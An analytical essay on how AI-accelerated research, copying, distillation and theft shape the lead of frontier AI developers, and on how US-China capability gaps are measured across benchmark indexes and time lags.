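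Three months later, new evidence moved the forecasts a long way in the other direction. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details might help its rivals speed up their own work, so it evidently thinks they could still learn a good deal from it.

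Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November. They now all think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If both kinds of AI arrive within the same year, a developer six months behind the leader might still employ human researchers when the leader's AI outperforms experts in almost every field. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

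The measured speed-up does not show whether the gains will compound, which depends on the still uncertain value of r. Progress jumps when AI takes over work from people, even if r is 0.7 and each later doubling takes longer than the last. The METR result is therefore good evidence that AI's role in improving AI has started to matter, but much weaker evidence that the gains will compound once people are no longer involved.

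### Crossing first

Suppose two developers both double their capability every six months, and the leader is one doubling ahead. The leader is the first to reach the level at which AI can do all the research, and it then progresses four times faster, doubling every six weeks. Eth and Davidson roughly guess that full automation would cause a similar jump, cutting the doubling time of software from about six months to a month or two, because the computers that trained such an AI could run millions of copies of it.

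At the old pace, the follower needs six months to reach the threshold. In that time, the leader doubles four times, so the ratio between them grows from 2 to 16. But the follower now doubles every six weeks too, so the four doublings it needs to reach the leader's current level take six months. The time lead is still six months, and it can't change when both developers follow the same h.

In general, crossing the threshold first raises the ratio to the power of the speed-up. A ratio of 2 becomes 16 (2⁴) if automation makes research four times faster, and about 1,000 (2¹⁰) if it makes research ten times faster. The effect is small in a close race. A one-month lead gives a ratio of 1.12 before the threshold, and only about 1.6 once both developers have crossed it with a fourfold speed-up.

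How the ratio changes after that depends on r. In the next table, each developer's first doubling after crossing takes six weeks, and r determines whether later doublings are longer or shorter. The leader crosses at month 0 and the follower at month 6.

| Month | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 7.6 | 16 | 31 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 16 | 130 |
| 12 | 2.9 | 16 | 7,600 |

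With r at 2, the leader's curve would reach infinity after about five months, before the follower had automated anything. The equation must fail before then, but it could still be right that the leader's AI becomes vastly better than anyone else's while the follower still depends on human researchers.

The ratio between two developers on the same path grows without limit only if r stays above 1. If r is 0.7, the leader's advantage peaks when the follower automates its own research, then shrinks. By month 24, the leader is only 1.7 times as capable as the follower. These numbers contradict the dominance doctrine's claim that any gap can only grow once AI does most AI research. The absolute difference in capability does keep growing when r is 0.7, as it would for any steady r above 0.5, so someone who measures the gap that way could still say that the lead is growing.

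The doctrine is right about the months between the leader crossing the threshold and the follower crossing it. During that time the ratio rises for every value of r in the table, and the follower cannot prevent this by working at its normal pace. The speed-up at Anthropic suggests that real automation is more gradual than a single threshold, which would spread the rise over a longer period. The follower would also get some benefit early if it automated parts of its research before the rest.

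### When software stops improving

Suppose the best possible software on the available chips is 1,000 times as good as the software each developer has when it automates research. With r at 1.2 and the same starting speeds, the leader hits this ceiling after a little more than nine months, when it is about 180 times as capable as the follower. The leader then stops improving, while the follower keeps accelerating. The leader is 32 times as capable as the follower after 12 months and about five times as capable after 14. The follower catches up after a little more than 15 months.

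A higher r would make the leader's advantage larger but not longer-lasting, because the follower would still reach the ceiling six months after the leader. Even a 180-fold advantage is temporary unless the leader uses those months to gain something that lasts, such as military control or most of the world's industry. If it does, the follower's catching up in AI later would make little difference.

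This assumes that both developers have the same ceiling. Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could stall well below any ultimate limit because of weaknesses in the AI that started it. If the leader stalled this way, a follower with a better starting point could pass it. Self-improvement also stalls in Burtsev's model, where hardening always brings the reproduction number below 1 as developers exhaust what their method can offer. A new kind of AI could then raise the ceiling and start the loop again.

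In an exchange on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about what would happen next. Davidson argued that once the leader's software stopped improving, a country like Germany would soon have AI that was about as good. If building the robots and factories that such AI made possible took many more years, Germany would have time to catch up in those too.

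Kokotajlo agreed that followers could catch up, or nearly catch up, if software progress stalled and industry then grew gradually for years. But he thought industrial growth would overlap with software progress. In his view, by the time a rival had closed a six-month gap in AI, the leader might have more than half of the world's economic output, weighted by its usefulness for further growth, and could cut the rival off.

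Davidson accepted that a leader with more than half of the world's useful physical capital within six months of the plateau could outgrow everybody else. But he doubted that factories and machines could multiply that fast, and in particular that they would double in less than three months so soon after the software explosion. The doubling time needed depends on the leader's starting share. If nobody else's capital grows, a country with a quarter of the world's capital needs to triple its stock, doubling it about every four months, while a country with 5% needs a 19-fold increase, or a doubling every six weeks. Kokotajlo argued that even a small country such as Israel might manage it, though he conceded that the United States would probably catch up quickly because it has so many more chips.

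Davidson also expected the leader to need help from companies that are hard to replace, such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines. If a second developer is only six months behind, ASML can refuse a bad offer from the leader and wait for the second developer to catch up. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that the leader could use sabotage to stop anyone else from building superintelligence for years, so ASML would have no other developer to wait for.

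## How followers catch up: copying, distillation, purchase and theft

In the last section's calculations, each developer did all its own research, so the follower had to rediscover every improvement. In practice, much of what a leader works out reaches its followers, a process economists call diffusion, although this doesn't give them any chips. Sometimes a follower picks up only an idea, such as that a model does better at mathematics if it reasons at length before answering. Sometimes it learns the method, meaning the code, data and settings that turn the idea into a working system. It may even get the trained model, a long list of numbers ("weights") that it can use without knowing how the leader found them.

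### The catch-up equation

In the simplest model of copying, the follower closes a fixed fraction c of the gap every month. Let G be the gap on a logarithmic scale, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two capabilities, and let g be the leader's growth rate. Then

G′ = g − cG

The leader's progress widens the gap by g each month, and copying narrows it by cG. A wider gap leaves more to copy, so the gap settles where the two cancel out:

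G = g/c

Both developers then grow at the rate g, so the time lead, G/g, is 1/c. This is the copying time, and it doesn't depend on how fast the leader grows.

Suppose copying takes six months. A leader that doubles its capability every six months stays twice as capable as the follower and six months ahead. If automated research then gives the leader four doublings every six months, the ratio rises to 16, but the time lead remains six months. If AI also speeds up copying fourfold, the ratio returns to 2 and the time lead falls to six weeks.

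The ratio takes a while to rise. Six months after the leader speeds up, the leader is about seven times as capable as the follower, and after a year about 12 times. The time lead dips below four months at first, because the leader's faster progress gives the follower more to copy.

Followers also do their own research. If that research alone would make a follower grow at rate s, the gap settles at (g − s)/c. In this example, a follower whose own research produces half the leader's growth rate would be three months behind instead of six.

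Copying mostly transfers software, so it does little to reduce a lead in chips. If the leader's software is twice as efficient as a follower's and it has ten times as many chips, it has 20 times the effective compute. If the follower copied the software instantly, the leader would still have ten times as much.

### Papers, staff and the knowledge that something works

Anyone can read a published paper the day it comes out and learn its idea and often its method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much this and other kinds of copying can help developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Sometimes a follower needs surprisingly little information. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

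Just knowing that something works can help followers catch up. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first showed it was possible. Once one developer makes a breakthrough, the others can put their effort into the same approach with much less risk of wasting it. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which became much easier to imitate as soon as OpenAI announced it and published a graph of its performance.

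Papers and announcements leave out most of the tacit know-how that researchers gain from practice, such as how to rescue a failing training run. Followers also still need to experiment. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them most of the trial and error.

Epoch AI adds that a follower would need perhaps three months to train its own version of a new model, even if it understood the model instantly. If copying takes three months, a leader that doubles its capability four times in six months would stay four times as capable as the follower. The follower could reduce that ratio by training faster, but not by getting better information.

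Publication can also favor the leader. Leaders read their followers' papers, and some methods save more computing power in larger training runs, so the developer with the most chips may gain the most from them.

Staff who change employers take tacit skill with them, but each knows only part of what the leader knows, and hiring takes time. Researchers also move toward the leaders as well as away from them. Epoch AI points out that some have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French developer, while others have left universities for the richest companies. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Faster AI research doesn't obviously make people change jobs faster, so the spread of knowledge through hiring may not keep up when progress accelerates.

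Epoch AI doubts that all these spillovers together could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

### Weights, data and stolen secrets

Released weights are the fastest way for followers to catch up. Anyone with enough chips to run the model can download and use it the same day. But the weights don't include the training data or instructions for making the next model.

The American leaders mostly keep their best weights private, so released weights spread capability among the followers more than they help them draw level with the leader. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, in a country that has become a major force in open weights. American developers benefit too. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used data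 from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot, early in training its own model.

Followers can also buy some of what they need. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that American companies sell training data to Chinese developers. Buying data saves a follower the work of producing it, but the follower still has to work out how to use it.

Espionage could transfer almost anything except chips and practical experience. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A follower that steals weights gets one finished model immediately, while stolen methods can help it with many later models.

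In the catch-up equation, stealing the leader's latest weights cuts the software gap to zero, but the gap then reopens. With four doublings every six months and a copying time of six months, the leader is about 1.5 times as capable as the thief a month after the theft and nearly six times as capable after half a year. The equation probably understates the benefit of theft if the stolen model can do AI research, because the thief can use the model to speed up its own progress.

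### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the original 2015 technique, the student model learned to match the probabilities that the teacher model gave to each possible output. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, customers who use a model over the internet can't see those probabilities, so followers now train on its written answers instead.

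AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a model by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appealed to developers short of computing power because they could reuse the answer to one expensive question many times.

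Distillation is legal, and developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI began complaining about this in early 2025. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee in February 2026 that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distill American models. Helen Toner's US Senate testimony (2026) lists a similar disclosure from Google.

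In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. So a follower can start collecting a new model's outputs within a day, even if training on them takes longer.

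By September, the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers, the largest by Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint warning. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' AI strategy and "not merely a supplement".

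Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own service, so its totals are probably good evidence of how much distillation it detected. They are weaker evidence of how much the Chinese models improved as a result. Both the American developers and their government have an interest in making distillation look important. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had mattered too.

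Interconnects used Anthropic's February figures to estimate how much the data could have helped. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open American model, was trained on about 20 billion tokens in one stage where such data is useful. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. Interconnects concluded that distillation helped the Chinese developers but wasn't a crucial factor in what they could do. On the same assumption about length, Alibaba's campaign would have yielded 1.5 to 4 trillion tokens, so distillation may have mattered more than Interconnects concluded.

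Epoch AI estimated how much computing power distillation saves. When DeepSeek distilled its model R1 into smaller models, the saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and far greater on a mathematics test. But on a hard mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power several-fold but doesn't close it. It calls the evidence patchy, though no better independent estimate seems to exist.

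Distillation leaves the most work to the follower in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many problems and learns from which attempts succeed. Interconnects explains that the follower's model has to learn from its own attempts, and that generating them takes most of the computing power. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written at the AI company Zyphra, similarly argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterward. It also suggests that Chinese developers could pay human experts for similar data, and that they distill mainly because it is far cheaper and less trouble.

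If so, a complete ban would slow them down without stopping them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be an example. It reportedly forbade its researchers to distill competitors' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). The newsletter Interconnect argued that developers inside large technology companies depend less on distillation because they have data from their own users. But Alibaba, a very large technology company, later ran the biggest distillation campaign by Anthropic's count.

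A model distilled from another can surpass it. Interconnects points out that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, was once ahead of its larger model, Opus, probably in part because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. A follower could in principle distill a leader's model into a better one if it added enough improvements of its own, but this becomes harder the longer the leader keeps its newest model private.

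### Renting the leader's AI as a researcher

A follower can also pay to use the leader's model for its own research. In Whitfill's example, a follower uses OpenAI's GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and saves the cost of developing the earlier models. Whitfill used the example to question whether self-improvement would secure a lead. In the earlier equation x′ = h(x), the follower's speed would then depend on the leader's capability instead of its own.

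Whitfill's claim that the follower would then be ahead seems too strong, because OpenAI also has GPT-8 and had it first. With the same number of chips, the two would progress at about the same speed and the follower would stay slightly behind. It could overtake OpenAI by using the money it had saved to buy more computing power. It would also need a training system good enough to produce a GPT-9, because renting GPT-8 doesn't give it the code and data OpenAI used. GPT-8 could presumably help it rebuild much of that.

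Whitfill doubted that anyone had shown how OpenAI could legally or technically stop GPT-8 from helping its competitors. Commenters replied that a leader could keep its best AI for internal use and sell weaker general models, narrow models, or products made by its AI. It could also limit how much each customer uses the model, since automated research may need a great deal of computing power. One commenter conceded that theft of the weights could still destroy the lead.

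Followers already use leaders' models to help develop their own. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to help develop its systems for building models and to advance its research on model design. Another Chinese company, SenseTime, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs.

Anthropic tried a technical ban in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model available to the public. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the model's documentation, which said that Fable would give less effective help with "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models. Users would not be able to tell when this happened. Within days, after an outcry, Anthropic switched to a filter like the ones it used for other restricted subjects.

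*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that work on the most advanced models overlaps with a lot of other AI research, including safety research. The change did not solve this problem, so a leader that wants to block its rivals this way will probably also block many customers who aren't rivals, or let some rivals through.

Keeping a model off the market protects it from distillation more reliably. Anthropic detected no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, two powerful models that it doesn't offer to the general public. A temporary delay also helps the leader, and Interconnects estimates that Fable 5 went on sale more than two months after Anthropic finished training it. The same delay protects a much larger advantage when progress is fast. If the leader doubles its capability every six months, its newest model is about 1.3 times as capable as one from two months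 earlier. With four doublings every six months, it is about 2.5 times as capable.

But the leader gives up sales by waiting, and customers may go to a competitor that doesn't. Forethought expects American AI companies to compete fiercely to sell their AI abroad, because it will be most valuable when combined with other countries' workers, factories and raw materials. Stopping such sales would take a large, coordinated government effort. A leader far ahead of everyone else could withhold its best model much more easily than one of three nearly level companies could.

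### The measures of 2026

Anthropic has made distillation harder. It uses classifiers (separate AI systems that look for suspicious requests) and can require users to prove their identity. It also hides Claude's full reasoning, which is especially useful for training, and shows customers a summary instead. Distillers found ways around this by changing earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction that rejects such changes. It applies at first to accounts opened since the end of August 2026 and, with the newest models, to everyone who connects their own software to Claude.

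The US government has responded to distillation mostly by gathering information and drafting rules. In April, a White House memorandum accused foreign organizations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It also acknowledged that the resulting models don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill that would publish a list of the organizations responsible and allow sanctions against them. A House committee approved it in April. In October, members of both parties proposed another bill, which would develop federal guidance on preventing distillation, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). By mid-October,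 the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on its export blacklist for distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

The companies' measures have had some effect, but followers have turned to whichever model is least protected. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's computer security skills after Anthropic's safeguards got in the way, then switched to an older Claude model and one from another American developer. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers turned to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs harder to distill. When several leaders are close together, the copying time depends mostly on the least protected one, so Anthropic's followers could catch up by using Gemini even if Anthropic blocked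 every distiller.

The crackdown's effect on Chinese developers will be hard to measure because the United States is also restricting their access to chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both pressures in November 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. If they do, the size of the lag won't show how much of it came from losing distillation and how much from the chip shortage. Comparing Chinese developers that had relied on distillation with ones that hadn't would give better evidence, provided they had similar access to chips.

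## How large the measured gaps are, and which measure is used

Published estimates of how far Chinese AI trailed American AI in 2026 are given either as percentages or in months. A small percentage gap and a gap of many months can both be right, because a few percent on a test can take many months to gain. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put it at a record-low 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards body NIST, put one Chinese model about eight months behind.

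### Reading a time lead off test scores

To measure a time lead, an analyst takes the follower's best score and looks up when the leader first reached that score. Developers release models only every few weeks or months, so the analyst rarely finds an exact match and has to decide how to handle the difference.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. On an index run by Epoch AI, it scored between two OpenAI models released on February 5 and March 5. Its lag was 5.3 months counting from the release of the weaker model and 4.4 months counting from that of the stronger one. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reported this range in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and also fitted a trend line to each country's best models. The lines were 6.1 months apart. Trend lines are less sensitive to the timing of single releases, but they would hide a real break in the trend.

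All these figures are backward-looking. To estimate a forward-looking lead, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. On the Chinese trend, they would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. On Moonshot's trend, it would take about eight and a half months. The same analyst using the same index could therefore put China about five months or nearly a year behind, depending on the measure.

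The measured gap also depends on the date. The day before Kimi K3 came out, the best Chinese model on Epoch's index was from Alibaba, and China was 7.1 months behind by the more generous way of counting. A day later, it was 4.4 months behind. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap within "weeks".

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

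A single test can't track AI progress for long, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones solve almost all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. A model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

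where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests.

Epoch AI's scale has arbitrary units, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch found that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. Both rates come from straight lines fitted to the models that set a record when they came out.

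Epoch recalculates every score when new test results arrive, so a gap can change even if no one releases a model. In its data from late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points. In the September data, it led by 10.7. At 14 points a year, that 2.9-point increase equals about two and a half months of progress.

### Why eight points became four months

Epoch AI compared the countries by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding the last day when the leading American model was no better. It treated scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and December 2025, China was seven months behind on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. Every model that led the index in those years was American.

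Epoch AI also found that open-weight models were an average of three months behind closed ones from January 2023 to October 2025. From January to late May 2026, the average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points.

At 14 points a year, however, 8 points should take about seven months:

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's rule for when an open model has caught up. Epoch draws many random samples from its test results and recalculates all the scores for each sample. If the open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as caught up, even though it may very probably be worse. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

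The remaining month probably comes from using an average pace. The top score rose faster than usual just before and during this period, from 150 in August 2025 to about 162 in April 2026. At that pace, 8 points take a little under six months.

The 5% rule works well for checking whether we can be confident that an open model is behind, but the lag it gives is a poor estimate of how far behind, because it gets shorter when the scores are less certain. A new model with few test results could appear to have caught up only because its score is uncertain. Six or seven months is a better estimate of the lag for early 2026. Epoch's uncertainty range for the gap, 7 to 11 points, corresponds to about six to nine months.

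The choice of rule also explains much of the apparent conflict between Epoch's headline figures, a seven-month lag of Chinese models behind American ones and a four-month lag of open models behind closed ones. Both figures mostly compare the same developers, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones are closed.

### How the gap can look nearly closed

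The percentage gap between two scores means very little because Epoch could have chosen any starting point for its scale. Eight points is 5% of a score of about 158, which was typical of the best models in early 2026. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap would be 14%.

Percentage gaps between preference ratings also depend on where the scale starts. On the website LM Arena, people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to calculate Elo ratings. A model rated 1,500 is 2.7% ahead of one rated 1,460, and voters would prefer it about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 to both ratings would cut the percentage gap to 1.6%, but voters would still prefer the higher-rated model just as often.

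Scores that can't exceed 100% do have a natural zero, but they get squeezed together near the top. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 in the formula above, and the leader stays 8 points ahead. When the follower is at 150, it scores 50% and the leader scores 69%. When the follower is at 170, the scores are 88% and 94%. The gap has shrunk from 19 percentage points to 6, although the time lead is the same if both improve at a steady pace. A record-low percentage gap is therefore weak evidence that a follower is catching up, unless the analyst has corrected for this squeezing.

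The choice of tests can matter even more. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 noted that 24 of the 35 tests measured vision or work as an agent, and that none measured skills such as computer security. In votes on web-page design, Kimi K3 beat every American model, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

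Kimi K3 did much worse on computer security. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American evaluation that included a test of whether models could build a working attack from a given software weakness. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

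Indexes that combine many tests also have this problem, because their results depend on how the tests are weighted. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, gives agents and short coding tasks 58% of the weight in its Intelligence Index, by scaling01's count. Kimi K3 was only about 1.5 months behind on that index, or 2.9 months if one compares trend lines. Extending those lines puts Chinese models ahead of American ones in late 2027, but on Epoch's index the lines never cross, which is a good reason not to put much trust in either forecast.

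Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI points to evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because developers of open models tune them more to public tests. If so, comparisons based on public tests make the followers look closer than they are.

Unreleased models bias the comparison in the same direction. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Who has the best AI for doing AI research depends on when developers can use their models internally, so the leaders' advantage is probably longer than the gap in public scores. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 argued that American companies spend longer on safety testing, which could add another month to their lead.

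### The newest estimates

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, came out in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. In early December, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the same index. New American releases could explain part of this gap, but 11 points would be a lot to gain in six weeks. The two reports may be comparing different versions or settings of the models. EconoTimes also reported that, on another index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached the level of an American model within 93 days.

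*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides the most useful recent evidence because it compares the two models on the same new tests. The models had to break into three simulated computer networks, and neither completed the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, so Moonshot took about four months to reach that level, or five if one counts until it published the weights. In July, AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in computer security, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It thinks the gap has broadly held since July.

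The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report in which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also put the lag at four months. The nine-month figure Ahmed reported in November is a warning about the future, so it doesn't conflict with a measured lag of four or five months.

### Companies within one country

Comparing countries hides equally large gaps between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, were very close in the middle of 2026, when their best models scored 161.7 and 162.5 on Epoch's index.

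The other large American developers were about as far behind as the Chinese ones. In mid-August, Google's best score was 157.1, just below Kimi K3's. That score came from one of Google's smaller models, so it may understate what the company could do. Google was a little over five months behind the leaders when it released that model, and Meta and xAI were about six months behind. By the same method, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind at its release. The French developer Mistral was 16 months behind with a model it released in April.

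Two of the leading developers are therefore much closer to each other than the United States is to China. If Anthropic slowed down for six months, OpenAI would overtake it long before a Chinese company did.

### Do developers that lag improve faster?

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) looked for direct evidence of catching up in LM Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. They examined 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. In each of eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, they compared how far the old model trailed the best rival with how much the new model improved on the old one.

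A gap that was 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The regression controlled for each developer's usual performance in each category and for changes that affected a whole category in a given quarter. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

This could be followers catching up, but it could also be regression to the mean. Suppose a developer's models are usually 50 points behind in coding, but one happens to be 70 points behind. If the next is 50 points behind again, the developer has improved by 20 points more than normal after a gap 20 points larger than normal. In the regression, this would look like perfect catching up, although the developer's usual gap has not changed.

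Raman and colleagues checked for one version of this problem. Ratings contain some random error, so an old model whose rating is too low by chance will seem both further behind and easier to improve on. They split 116,257 votes at random into two halves, rated the models separately on each, and found that such errors would produce a slope of only about 0.1, compared with the 0.48 they measured. Correcting for the errors barely changed their result.

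But this rules out only errors in the ratings. A model can really be worse at coding than its developer's models usually are, and the next one can really be back to normal. Three things suggest that this explains much of the result:

- When Raman and colleagues compared categories within the same release, the slope rose to 0.95. An unusual weakness in one category was almost completely gone by the next release, which is what one would expect if such weaknesses were mostly accidents.
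- If developers were chasing the leader, a stronger rival should predict a stronger new model. It didn't, once the strength of the old model was taken into account.
- The regression compares each model with the developer's average over only about nine replacements, and that average includes the later models. Even if ratings wandered at random with no catching up at all, a standard formula for this bias gives a false slope of roughly 0.3.

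The slope of 0.48 is therefore weak evidence that followers catch up. The study does not claim a cause and says its data can't identify the mechanism.

Its other main finding, which doesn't depend on this regression, is that the top of the leaderboard has become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the distance from the top-rated model to the tenth shrank by 53%, and the distance to the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Some of this crowding would happen anyway as more developers enter more models, since the tenth-best of 400 models is usually closer to the top than the tenth-best of 100. Voters may also find it harder to tell two good answers apart, even if one model is much better at difficult work.

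### Have time leads changed since progress sped up?

The table uses Epoch's September 2026 scores to measure the American lead over China by one method throughout. It lists every American model that set a record from September 2024 to February 2026, and how much time passed before a Chinese model scored higher.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model above it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
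| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking | 3.8 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |

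The first five lags and the last five both average 6.5 months. Single entries are unreliable, because some of the Chinese models won by a fraction of a point and most scores are uncertain by about two points either way. Still, there is no sign that the time lead has grown or shrunk since progress sped up.

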